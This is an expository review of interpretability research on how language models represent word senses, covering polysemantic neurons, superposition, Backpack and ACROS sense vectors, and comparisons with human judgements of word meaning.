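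One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why describing a neuron by its inputs can give a different result from describing it by its output. The neuron responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". An automatic description of the inputs that activate it doesn't mention the name.

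The neuron resembles one that responds to "bank" in both senses, except that the word is one the model is about to produce. It adds the same vector for the software and for the evangelist, so later layers can only distinguish the two Johns using other information in the stream.

The Jacobian lens has only one direction per token, so a neuron that promoted "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers would probably count as adding one concept. The 1% figure is therefore good evidence that neurons rarely mix unrelated outputs, but it gives little evidence about whether they separate the senses of a word.

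In recent models, a neuron's activation can be negative, in which case the neuron adds its output vector in reverse, as the "John" neuron does. With the toy vector (0, 1), a positive activation would push the stream toward money and a negative one toward rivers. One neuron could therefore push the stream toward either sense of "bank", but not both at once.

Some neurons seem to respond to more than particular words. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to use as detectors of harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron that only matched word forms would have little advantage over a list of keywords.

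### Neurons with one main job

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire make a broader case for studying neurons. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

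Cammarata attributes most of the remaining variety to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one trigger and extends to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, even though the first and last triggers look unrelated. Because the neuron started with spelling and extended to meaning, it is hard to classify as either a word-form neuron or a meaning neuron.

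The 90% figure doesn't show how many neurons distinguish word senses, because an auditor could count a neuron active on every use of "bank" as detecting one thing (the word) or two (lenders and riversides). Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the auditor includes.

In the technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the researchers tried to avoid having to decide what counts as one concept. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its uses into "modes" with similar connections. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. An exception was a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. The link could be the weather or the letters "ado", which appear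 in both words.

Modes would be useful for studying homonyms. If "bank" activates a neuron through the same connections in both senses, and later neurons use its output in the same way, the neuron probably detects the word rather than its meaning. If the connections differ, the model may be using them to distinguish the senses, even though the neuron is active for both.

Tigges and colleagues also tested written descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy for a neuron that responds to a word regardless of its meaning, because random passages seldom contain that word. For "bank", a harder test would be to predict the neuron's activity separately for passages where the word means a lender and passages where it means a riverside.

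The choice of text matters for the same reason. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and proposes tests on unusual material, such as gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A random sample can also miss rare senses. In the CoarseWSD-20 test sentences, 95% of the uses of "bank" are financial, so 20 random examples of the word would all be financial 37% of the time. A neuron that ignored the sense completely would then appear to have a single meaning.

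### Strong and weak activations

The Goodfire results may be compatible with Ait Hou and Hwa's finding that fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons were selective for the senses of a word. A neuron that responds to Colorado has a clear role, but it would count as non-selective for the senses of "bank". The two groups also consider different activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. One of Ait Hou and Hwa's measures of overlap counts a neuron as active if the size of its activation is above the median for the sentence. Half of all neurons are therefore active by definition, and two random halves would have 33% of their combined members in common. Overlap based on word form could be widespread among weak activations even if the strong ones have clear roles.

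Weak activations may not matter much individually. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. The test removed nothing from one other MLP, which processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) included that MLP and ranked all the neurons together. Keeping the loss increase within 2.9% then required 12% of the active neurons.

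inneratom-ai also measured 22 other models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, explaining how a large model handles one occurrence of "bank" could therefore involve a very large number of them.

In mixture-of-experts models, the router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two such models, expert neurons activated most strongly on a narrow range of tokens. Much of that narrowness came from the router, which sorts tokens before the neurons receive them. inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked for this effect in the model that Goodfire used.

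### Is superposition the cause?

Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that a substantial part of polysemanticity comes from shared word forms, but they don't deny that superposition exists. Cammarata goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known early examples. One was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. After changes to the architecture, with the model size and training data held fixed, nearly all the neurons in that model's last layer became easy to interpret. This is strong evidence that a lack of capacity didn't make those neurons hard to interpret, but the image model doesn't process words, so the result can't show how a language model handles "bank".

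In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), also at Anthropic, start from the opposite view, describing neurons as polysemantic and saying that models use superposition to increase their capacity. They disagree with Shone and Dunlap less than it seems, because a neuron can take part in several computations, as Turner and colleagues say, and still add a vector with one recognizable meaning, as the "John" neuron does.

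*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that a response to several triggers is weak evidence for superposition. It adds that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so the success of sparse autoencoders doesn't prove superposition either. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can become polysemantic even in models with spare capacity. They also cite a warning to those who favor neurons that random directions can have top-activating examples as coherent as those of trained neurons.

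Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that models compress features in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, even a neuron that responds to only one sense of a word, such as "bank" as a lender, could write to a direction in the stream that overlaps with many others.

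Training the same model from several random starting points would help distinguish the explanations. If superposition combines unrelated concepts only because they rarely interfere, many combinations should work about equally well, so which concepts share neurons should change from one run to the next. If the word form is responsible, both uses of "bank" should share neurons in every run.

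## Models built with separate sense vectors

Little evidence supports the claim that ordinary transformers store a separate vector for each sense of a word. But researchers can build a model with several fixed vectors per word and then examine what those vectors represent.

### How a Backpack model works

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, introduced a left-to-right model that gives every token in the vocabulary several "sense vectors". The sense vectors for "bank" are the same in every text. To predict the next token, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the tokens so far, giving each a weight that depends on the context:

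*o* = Σ α(*j*, *ℓ*) C(*j*, *ℓ*)

The sum covers every position *j* in the text so far and every sense number *ℓ*. C(*j*, *ℓ*) is sense vector *ℓ* of the token at position *j*, and α(*j*, *ℓ*) is that vector's weight, which is never negative. The unembedding then turns *o* into a score for each possible next token.

Suppose "bank" has two sense vectors. The first adds 3 to the score of "account" and −1 to the score of "eroded", and the second adds −1 to "account" and 2 to "eroded". In a text about loans, the model might weight the first vector by 0.8 and the second by 0.1, so "account" gets 2.3 and "eroded" gets −0.6. In a text about rivers, the weights might be 0.1 and 0.8, so "account" gets −0.5 and "eroded" gets 1.5. No later layer transforms the vectors, so context can change how much a sense vector contributes but not which tokens it favors.

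A Backpack uses an ordinary transformer to calculate the weights on its sense vectors, so it still determines the meaning of "bank" from context in an ordinary residual stream.

The main Backpack models have 16 sense vectors for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, or about 804,000 in total. Storing them all separately would take 620 million parameters, according to *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024). Instead, the largest Backpack stores one embedding per token and uses a shared network with 46 million parameters to expand each embedding into 16 sense vectors.

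### What the vectors represent

These are some of the tokens that five sense vectors of "science" favor most:

| Sense number | Favored tokens |
|---|---|
| 3 | fiction, fictional, literacy, denial |
| 7 | replication, citation, Hubble |
| 8 | clones, experiments, rats |
| 9 | religion, religions |
| 10 | settled, settle |

The vectors for "science" don't divide its meaning as a dictionary would. Hewitt and colleagues say that the vectors reflect "predictive utility" and don't align with traditional word senses. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026), which builds on Backpacks, also cautions that their senses are not discrete, interpretable categories.

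A sense number tends to play a similar role for many words. Sense 12 favors related words, such as "quick" and "fast" for "quickly". Sense 14 favors the objects of verbs, such as "bridges" for "build". Sense 3 favors likely next tokens, such as "cutter" for "pizza". For "interest", sense 3 favors both "rate" and "groups", so one sense vector covers two dictionary senses, the price of a loan and a shared concern.

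The number of vectors per token doesn't match the number of senses in dictionaries either. Every token gets 16 vectors, while most words in WordNet have a single sense. In a test with smaller models, perplexity fell from 38.6 with one vector per token to 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64. Very few words have close to 64 meanings, so the extra vectors must help in other ways.

Some sense vectors affect grammar. In *Interpretability and Controllability of Backpack LMs*, Chen and Kim found that sense 5 of "the" lowers the scores of plural verbs such as "were" and "remain". Increasing its weight made the model favor singular verbs in sentences with two joined verbs, like "the author laughs and smiles", and decreasing it had the opposite effect. They also copied the context weights from plural sentences into matching singular ones. Although the subjects were still singular, the model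 switched to a plural verb in all 20 sentences with joined verbs, but in only 7 of 20 simpler ones.

Chen and Kim came closer to ordinary word senses when they included the context weights. They grouped words by the evidence the model used to choose "black" over each one. This put "white" in a group with "British" and "German" for sense 0, and in a group with "Red" for sense 1. When they grouped the sense vectors alone, "white" appeared only with forms of "black" and "white" for both senses. The distinction between ethnicity and color was clearer in how the model used the vectors than in the vectors themselves. The match with ordinary senses is still loose, since the first group also included "director" and "been".

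### Similarity, control and cost

Hewitt and colleagues compared the sense vectors with people's ratings of how similar or related two words are. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Vectors | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | RG-65 | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, sense 12 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Backpack, sense 14 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.591 | 0.655 |
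| Embeddings of a 124M transformer | 0.478 | 0.363 | 0.634 | 0.681 |
| Embeddings of GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 0.492 | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.673 |

Sense 12 beat the much larger GPT-J on three of the four tests. But the tests present words without context, so they show that one vector captures a word's general meaning well and leave open whether different vectors capture different senses.

Experiments that edit the sense vectors are stronger evidence that the vectors do what they appear to do. Sense 10 of words like "nurse" and "CEO" makes the pronoun that fits the gender stereotype more likely. After prompts such as "My CEO said that", the Backpack made one of "he" and "she" 4.34 times as likely as the other on average. Removing sense 10 of the profession reduced this ratio to 2.88, and adjusting sense 10 separately for each profession reduced the ratio to 2.16. In an ordinary transformer,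 removing the difference between "he" and "she" from the profession's embedding only reduced the ratio from 7.02 to 6.72.

A gender stereotype isn't a sense of "nurse", however. Later work used sense vectors to store facts. For example, *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* taught a Backpack the capital of Nauru by adjusting sense vectors of "aur", a fragment of the country's name that has no meaning of its own.

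The largest Backpack had 170 million parameters, including a 124-million-parameter transformer that calculated the weights. It predicted text about as well as that transformer did alone, with a perplexity of 20.1 against 20.2, but took about 1.4 times as long to run. It was better at predicting words that depend on distant context (37.5% against 34.9%) and worse on a test of grammar (76.3% against 81.9%). Hewitt and colleagues didn't test larger models and say they don't know whether Backpacks are as expressive as transformers.

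### Adding sense vectors to a finished model

In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji (2026) first tried to convert an existing transformer, SmolLM2-360M, into a Backpack. Its perplexity rose from 25.1 to between 196 and 357 in the three main attempts, one of which left all the original weights unchanged. As an explanation, they point out that 32 directions, one for each sense vector of a token, capture only 84.9% of the variance in the model's final vectors, and that capturing 95% would take 287. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully explain the failure, because different tokens have different sense vectors, which together can cover many more than 32 directions. Still, the failure suggests that an ordinary transformer's final vectors are not already close to a weighted sum of a few fixed vectors per token.

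Their alternative, ACROS, keeps the original model and adds to its output:

new final vector = original final vector + *g* × (weighted sum of sense vectors)

The gate *g* is a single learned number that starts at zero, so the new model initially behaves exactly like the original. Cruz and Aji froze the original model and trained only the network that produces the sense vectors, a small attention layer that sets their weights, and the gate. They trained the new model on 10.5 billion tokens of web text to predict the next token and to match the original model's predictions. They also penalized it when a token's 32 sense vectors pointed the same way.

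Some of the resulting vectors look more like dictionary senses than the Backpack's do. For "article", one is close to "published", another to "newspaper" and a third to "judiciary", which suggests an article of law. Others are close to "topic" and "substance", which are harder to match with a dictionary sense.

Perplexity barely changed, from 25.1 to 25.09. This is unsurprising, because the gate ended up at −0.051 and the sense vectors contributed only about 1.7% of the final vector. Their contribution is also added after the last layer, so no layer processes it. The model can therefore do almost all of its predicting without the sense vectors. In a version with 1.7 billion parameters, the gate was even closer to zero (−0.018).

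### Disambiguation and steering with ACROS

To identify a word's sense, Cruz and Aji represented each use by 32 numbers, one for how active each sense vector was. They did the same for each WordNet definition, in the form "bank: a financial institution", and chose the definition with the highest cosine similarity. These are the F1 scores on a standard benchmark of 7,253 word uses:

| Method | F1 |
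|---|---|
| ACROS, 32 sense vectors per token | 64.95 |
| ACROS, 8 sense vectors per token | 64.91 |
| Same matching with SmolLM2's own vectors | 63.75 |
| SmolLM2, choosing the most probable definition | 56.24 |
| Always choosing WordNet's first sense | 65.2 |
| BEM, a system trained on sense labels | 79.0 |

ACROS, which used no sense labels, did slightly worse than always choosing the first sense. BERT's centroids, which used labels, scored 71.1 on this benchmark. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.6 for a specialized model with 298 million parameters. It also reports that the best large language models chose the right sense about 95% of the time on a corrected version of a similar benchmark.

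ACROS also worked on two other models, Pythia-410M (64.99) and OPT-350M (64.46), and scored 64.18 on the larger SmolLM2. All five versions scored suspiciously close to the first-sense rule. If the definitions had nearly identical similarity scores, rounding could produce ties, and a program that breaks ties by taking the first option would often choose WordNet's first sense. Counting how often ACROS chose that sense would help rule this out.

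The steering test used 5,161 sentences for which people had suggested substitutes for a word, such as "story" or "piece" for "article". The researchers increased the contribution of one of the word's sense vectors by 20% and checked whether the substitutes became more likely. This worked in 89.8% of cases when they picked the sense vector using the model's own top predictions. It always worked when they picked the vector using the substitutes themselves, but that result means little because a random vector worked half the time and they had 32 to choose from.

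The effects were tiny. With the fairer method, the substitutes' combined probability rose by a factor of about 1.0011 on average, enough to raise 10% to 10.011%.

Cruz and Aji argue that ACROS steers more precisely than editing a single number in the original final vector, but their comparison shows no clear advantage for sense vectors. The single-number edit had 6.2 times the effect on the substitutes and caused 31 times the KL divergence from the original predictions. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the size of a small edit, so shrinking the single-number edit to match the effect of ACROS would divide its KL divergence by about 39, leaving it slightly lower than that of ACROS.

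### Finding sense vectors or adding them

The sense vectors in ACROS come from a new network with 129 million parameters, more than a third as many as the original model, SmolLM2, has. They therefore don't show that SmolLM2 had sense vectors before the new network was trained.

The strongest argument for the opposite reading is that ACROS could work only because the model already distinguished the senses. The new network processes one token at a time, so it produces the same 32 vectors for "bank" in every text. Only the weights depend on context, and a layer with just 1.8 million parameters calculates them from the frozen model's final vectors. This layer was trained without labels for the correct sense. SmolLM2's own vectors scored only 1.2 points lower in the same matching test. Cruz and Aji conclude that ACROS makes existing information about meaning easier to access.

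This is a reasonable argument for the difference claim, but not for the storage claim. Given the toy vectors for "bank", (4, 3) and (4, −3), an added component could store two new vectors and use the sign of the second number to choose between them. The component would depend on information already in the stream, but the two stored vectors would be new.

Wang, Kollias and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Sense Embeddings for Language Models and Knowledge Distillation*, offer a different argument for the opposite reading, based on sense vectors taken from the model itself. They collected each token's last-layer vectors from many texts, grouped them into usually ten clusters, and saved the cluster centers. They then replaced every last-layer vector with one of the saved centers for its token. Llama 3 8B's average score on 16 classification tasks fell only from 71.58 to 68.78, and DeBERTa-v3-large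 lost at most about three points on any of eight tasks. A short list of vectors per token was therefore nearly enough for these tasks.

But the researchers made the list by clustering, and they set the number of clusters. *Decoder-based Sense Knowledge Distillation* (2026) builds its sense dictionary the same way. The clusters for "novel" separated the adjective from the noun, but also separated graphic novels from other novels. Classification is also an easy test, because a model like DeBERTa usually bases its answer on the vector of a special token at the start of the text, and ten clusters of that vector might simply sort the texts by answer. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the models could still generate text, and they first converted Llama into a model that attends in both directions.

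Training a component on top of a frozen network can also produce abilities that the network never learned. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze transformer layers with random weights and trained only the embeddings and unembedding. The models reached 100% accuracy on four tasks, including adding ten-digit numbers. Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random layers already had these abilities and needed only the right encoding, which would mean that even an untrained network can contain an ability in this sense.

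A similar problem affects probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a small neural network to predict parts of speech from ELMo's vectors with 97.3% accuracy. Accuracy was still 92.8% when they gave each word an arbitrary label, which the network could only memorize. ACROS is less open to this objection because it had no sense labels to memorize, but it could still have learned about meaning from its 10.5 billion tokens of training text.

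Running ACROS on a model with randomized layers would test whether its score depends on what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, recommend this kind of control for sparse autoencoders, whose features can look interpretable even when the model's weights are random. If ACROS still scored about 65 with random layers, its original score would be little evidence of what SmolLM2 had learned. A much lower score would support the view that ACROS relies on distinctions SmolLM2 had already learned.

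## Comparison with human judgements of word meaning

Most experiments so far compare a model's vectors with sense labels from a dictionary. When the two don't match, the model may have failed to separate the senses, or the word's uses may not fall into the groups the dictionary lists. Some lexicographers doubt that distinct senses exist at all. Psychologists have studied this question in people and compared the results with distances between vectors.

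### The case against distinct senses

Kilgarriff (1997), in *I don't believe in word senses*, starts with a standard test for ambiguity. "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes" can refer to two fish or two medieval weapons but not one of each, so "pike" is ambiguous. "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick" allows one left hand and one right, so "hand" is merely unspecific. The test gives clear results only where people's intuitions are already clear. If Ellen bought some beans and so did Harry, it's hard to say whether one could have bought plants and the other food.

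In Kilgarriff's account, the basic units are individual uses of a word. A lexicographer collects many uses, groups similar ones and writes a definition for each group. How finely to divide them depends on who the dictionary is for, so senses exist only relative to a purpose. "Pike" is an extreme case because almost any purpose requires distinguishing the fish from the weapon.

"Handbag" is a more typical word. About 97% of its 715 uses in the British National Corpus have the ordinary meaning. In others, it refers to a weapon, often Margaret Thatcher's, or to a genre of dance music. General dictionaries leave these uses out because they are rare, but a dictionary of 1990s music journalism would include the genre.

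Language models learn to predict text, so on this account they should learn any distinction that helps with prediction, even if no dictionary lists it. The sense vectors of Backpack models are consistent with this, because they reflect likely next words more than dictionary meanings.

Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord (2013), in *Measuring Word Meaning in Context*, tested whether people see senses as all-or-nothing. They asked untrained annotators to rate how well every WordNet sense of a word fitted a sentence, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). These are some of the ratings that eight people gave for "it is easy to dismiss our actions as irrelevant":

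| Sense of "dismiss" (shortened) | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Bar from attention | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 |
| Cease to consider | 1, 4, 1, 3, 2, 2, 1, 3 | 2.13 |
| End someone's employment | 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.50 |
| Declare void | 1, 1, 1, 4, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 1.75 |

Three of the eight annotators gave one sense a 5 and every other sense a 1, as a traditional annotator would. The other five saw at least a slight connection to a second sense. But averages can exaggerate how graded the judgments are, because people may each see a fairly clear boundary but put it in different places. The sense "declare void" averages 1.75, but everyone rated it either 1 or 4.

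Coarser senses did not solve the problem. Erk and colleagues found that people's ratings were often incompatible with any division into non-overlapping senses. They also describe OntoNotes, which merged senses to try to reach 90% agreement among annotators. Some words, such as "leave", fell short even after several revisions of their senses.

In a second task, people rated how similar two uses of a word were, without seeing a list of senses. The ratings obeyed the triangle inequality, meaning that if one use is close to a second and the second is close to a third, the first and third can't be very far apart. Distances between points in ordinary space also obey this rule, so it is reasonable to represent uses as points, as a language model does. The angle between two vectors satisfies the rule too, but cosine distance sometimes violates it.

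More recent work has looked for sense clusters without using labels. According to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, Mosolova and colleagues (2025) tested such methods on data from SemCor, with realistic proportions of common and rare senses. None of the methods, including asking a large language model to group the uses, beat simply putting all uses of a word in one cluster. This suggests that a dictionary's senses are not usually the most obvious groups. It doesn't show that the vectors lack sense information, because a single cluster is hard to beat when one sense accounts for most uses.

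### Arranging senses by relatedness

Even if word senses are partly a convenience, some are clearly more related than others. Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, tested whether BERT reflects these differences in relatedness. They asked 105 students to arrange a word's WordNet senses, shown with definitions and example sentences, on a two-dimensional canvas, with related senses close together. The study covered 32 words, and each student arranged the senses of about half of them.

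The researchers summed BERT's last four layers at each use of a word in SemCor, averaged the results for each sense, and measured the cosine distances between the averages. The rank correlation between BERT's distances and the students' was 0.565, compared with 0.062 for random arrangements. BERT's correlation with the students was lower for words with many similarly common senses (0.345) than for the other words (0.570).

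Homonymous senses were further apart than polysemous ones in both the students' judgements and BERT's vectors. For "table", the furniture sense was closer to the table-setting sense than either was to the data sense. A linear classifier trained on BERT's vectors separated homonymous senses almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.992, but scored only 0.752 on polysemous ones.

The lower score for polysemes may reflect inconsistent labels in SemCor rather than distinctions that BERT misses, because a classifier can't reliably reproduce inconsistent labels. Figures collected by Erk and colleagues show that SemCor's annotators agreed on only 78.6% of labels, and the annotators probably disagreed more about related senses than about unrelated ones.

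Nair and colleagues also counted how often the classifier confused each pair of senses. These counts correlated better with the students' arrangements than cosine distance did on the same words (0.649 against 0.518), possibly because a classifier can ignore numbers in the vectors that have nothing to do with sense. But the higher figure was calculated from every entry in the tables, which seems to include each sense paired with itself. Those entries would raise the correlation, since a sense is most related to itself and the classifier usually labels it correctly.

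The experiment shows that BERT's vectors reflect degrees of relatedness, but it can't settle whether the senses are real categories, because the students received a ready-made list of senses and could only decide how far apart to put them.

### Rating pairs of sentences

In *RAW-C*, Trott and Bergen (2021) avoided this problem by asking about uses instead of definitions. For each of 112 words, they wrote two sentences for each of two meanings, usually changing only one word between sentences. For "bat", they wrote "He saw a fruit bat", "He saw a furry bat", "He saw a wooden bat" and "He saw a baseball bat". This gave six pairs per word and 672 in total. Rivière and Trott later used the noun pairs to look for attention heads that attend to the disambiguating word.

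Trott and Bergen asked 77 students to rate how related two uses of a word were, from 0 (totally unrelated) to 4 (same meaning). The median rating was 4 for uses with the same sense, 2 for different senses of a polyseme and 0 for different senses of a homonym. They classified a word as a polyseme if dictionaries listed both meanings under one entry, as with "lamb" the animal and "lamb" the meat.

The cosine distance between BERT's vectors for two uses of a word had a correlation of -0.58 with people's ratings of how related the uses were, while one person's ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with everyone else's. BERT underestimated how related people found uses with the same sense, and overestimated how related they found unrelated senses of a homonym. Trott and Bergen later suggested that people have sense categories that make uses of the same sense seem more similar and uses of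 different senses seem less similar.

This pattern alone is weak evidence for categories, because any imperfect predictor would produce something similar. Ratings and distances have different scales, so comparing them requires a conversion, presumably a linear fit. With a correlation of 0.58, the predicted rating is only about 0.34 points (0.58²) above average for pairs that people rate one point above average, and about 0.34 points below average for pairs they rate one point below. The highest-rated pairs will mostly share a sense and the lowest-rated will mostly be homonyms, so the predictions will be too low for same-sense pairs and too high for homonyms.

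On RAW-C, BERT and ELMo also failed to place homonyms reliably further apart than polysemes, although BERT succeeded in the canvas experiment. One likely reason is that Nair and colleagues averaged vectors over many uses, which cancels out much of the unrelated context. Each RAW-C vector comes from a single short sentence that shares almost all its words with the other sentence in the pair, and these shared words probably make unrelated senses look more similar.

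Some of what BERT's distances miss may come from experience outside text. *Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms* (2022) collected ratings of how strongly the same words, in their RAW-C sentences, involve perception and bodily action. Differences in these ratings helped predict how closely related people judged two uses of a word to be, even after accounting for BERT's distances and the dictionary's sense boundaries.

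Larger models trained only on text have nevertheless closed much of the gap. A correlation of 0.58 means BERT's distances explain about 34% of the variance in the ratings. The best Pythia model that Rivière and Trott tested explained 60%, close to the figure for agreement between people. The comparison with BERT isn't exact, because Rivière and Trott used only nouns and chose the best layer of each model. The gains shrink as models grow. The 410-million-parameter model reached 92% of the 12-billion-parameter model's score with about 3% of the parameters.

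When human agreement is measured by comparing one person's judgements with the average of the others', as in RAW-C, that person's quirks and mistakes lower the agreement score. A model could predict the average better than a typical person does, so this score isn't an upper limit for models.

The *Technical Manual* also describes a Spanish counterpart to RAW-C by Rivière and colleagues (2025), which uses ambiguous nouns in closely matched sentences. They compared people's ratings with cosine distances from each layer of several models in the BERT family. The comparison can show which layers best match human judgments in Spanish, but it doesn't cover left-to-right models.

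### Evidence that people use sense categories

People rating relatedness on a scale might consciously think of dictionary senses that play no role when they read. In *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous* (Trott and Bergen, 2023), the researchers therefore measured how quickly people understood a word after seeing it in another sentence. They compared three kinds of theory:

- People store separate entries for a word's meanings, as in a dictionary. Crossing from one sense to another should slow readers down, but smaller differences in context should not matter.
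- Meaning is a continuous space without sense boundaries. Only the distance between two uses should matter.
- Meaning is continuous, but categories distort the space. Both distance and sense boundaries should matter.

In the first experiment, 180 students read sentences one at a time and pressed a key to indicate whether each made sense. "They liked the marinated lamb" might come just before "They liked the roasted lamb" or "They liked the friendly lamb". Other sentences were nonsense, so the students had to pay attention. The experiment used BERT's cosine distance to measure how far apart two uses of a word were.

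| Second sentence | Correct answers | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Same sense as the first | 89.3% | 1,068 ms |
| Different sense | 79.9% | 1,159 ms |

Readers were about 9 percentage points less accurate and 91 milliseconds slower when the word's sense changed. A change of sense still predicted accuracy and response time after Trott and Bergen accounted for the distance between the two uses in BERT. Greater distance also slowed responses, even between uses with the same sense, but had no detectable effect on accuracy. A second experiment with 187 students gave the same results. Trott and Bergen concluded that people represent word meanings in a continuous space that also contains distinct sense categories. They found no evidence that a change of sense had a larger effect for homonyms than for polysemes.

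The main difficulty is that BERT's distance is only a rough measure of how different two uses seem to a person. Suppose two pairs of sentences are equally far apart in BERT, but a dictionary puts one pair under the same sense and the other under different senses. The second pair probably differs more in ways that BERT's distance doesn't capture. The dictionary's label would then predict slower responses even if human meaning were completely continuous.

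Trott and Bergen tried to rule this out. The boundary effect survived when they used ELMo instead, and when they added a measure of sensorimotor differences. They also tested whether they could reproduce it by adjusting BERT's distance *x*. In one version, they subtracted a fixed amount from *x* if the two uses had the same sense in the dictionary and added that amount if they didn't. In another, they made the same adjustment using a cutoff on *x* itself, without consulting the dictionary. They also tried both versions with scaling instead of fixed amounts. These are the correlations with the RAW-C ratings, again without the minus sign:

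| Adjustment to BERT's distance | Using a cutoff | Using dictionary senses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Fixed amount | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Scaling | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The dictionary-based versions also predicted response times better than BERT's distance alone, while the cutoff versions did worse. Trott and Bergen concluded that statistics from text, at least as models like BERT capture them, are not enough to explain the effect of sense categories.

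This goes further than the experiment allows. A cutoff uses only one number per pair, the cosine distance, and a probe or a learned projection might find information in the full vectors that this distance misses. A better test would fit a projection on some words, measure the distances between other words' uses after projecting them, and check whether the dictionary's labels still help to predict response times. Repeating the analysis with distances from a large Pythia model would also be useful, though BERT-large matched the relatedness ratings better than BERT-base but predicted response times worse.

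The choice of words probably favored categories too. The researchers dropped three words because neither dictionary they consulted separated the two meanings, as with a "glossy magazine" and a "sports magazine". They dropped eight more, all classified as homonyms, because students didn't find the supposed same-sense uses very related. Readers and dictionaries therefore largely agreed on the remaining words. Kilgarriff's argument is compatible with the existence of such words, and the experiment doesn't show that the uses of "handbag" have sharp boundaries.

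### Three uses of "lamb"

If meaning is graded, a yes-or-no probe can impose a boundary that the vectors don't contain. Consider three uses of "lamb" with invented vectors, in which the first number represents the word form and the second represents how strongly the context suggests an animal instead of meat:

| Use | Vector |
|---|---|
| "She stroked the friendly lamb" | (4, 3) |
| "The butcher bought the live lamb" | (4, 1) |
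| "They carved the roast lamb" | (4, −1) |

The second number falls in equal steps of 2, so no natural gap separates the animal from the meat. A probe with weights (0, 1) and a threshold of 0 sorts all three uses correctly into the dictionary's senses. But if the labels were "pet" and "farm product" instead, a threshold of 2 would also give perfect accuracy. Neither result would show that the model has a category boundary at the probe's threshold.

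The cosine distance is 0.08 between the friendly and live lambs, and 0.12 between the live and roast lambs. Trott and Bergen's fixed adjustment, set to the 0.4 that best fitted their ratings, changes these to −0.32 and 0.52. A negative distance makes no sense geometrically, but the formula only has to predict ratings. The adjustment makes two nearly equal distances very different, and the whole change comes from the dictionary. A reader might really find the step from the live lamb to the roast harder, even though the model's vectors change only gradually.

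A researcher could look for a boundary in the vectors by scoring many uses along the probe's direction and plotting the scores without labels. Two groups with few uses between them would suggest a category, provided the sentences included intermediate cases like the live lamb. A collection of only "friendly" and "roast" lambs would show a gap even if the vectors had no boundary. The researcher could also train the probe on graded ratings like those of Erk and colleagues, then test whether it predicts differences between uses that share a dictionary sense.

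The *Technical Manual* proposes grouping a word's uses by the subject of the article they appear in, instead of by dictionary sense. "Current" would then have separate groups for physics, economics and geography. This requires neither a dictionary nor a trained classifier, but it still assigns every use to exactly one group.

Some uses of a word fit more than one sense. "Sanction" can mean punishment or approval, and Kilgarriff discusses a sentence that lists it alongside "vindication" and "enforcement", where it seems to have both meanings. A probe with two labels would have to assign this use to one of them. A score near the threshold could mean that the vector represents both meanings, something more general like "control", or neither meaning clearly.

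## When a probe finds information the model does not use

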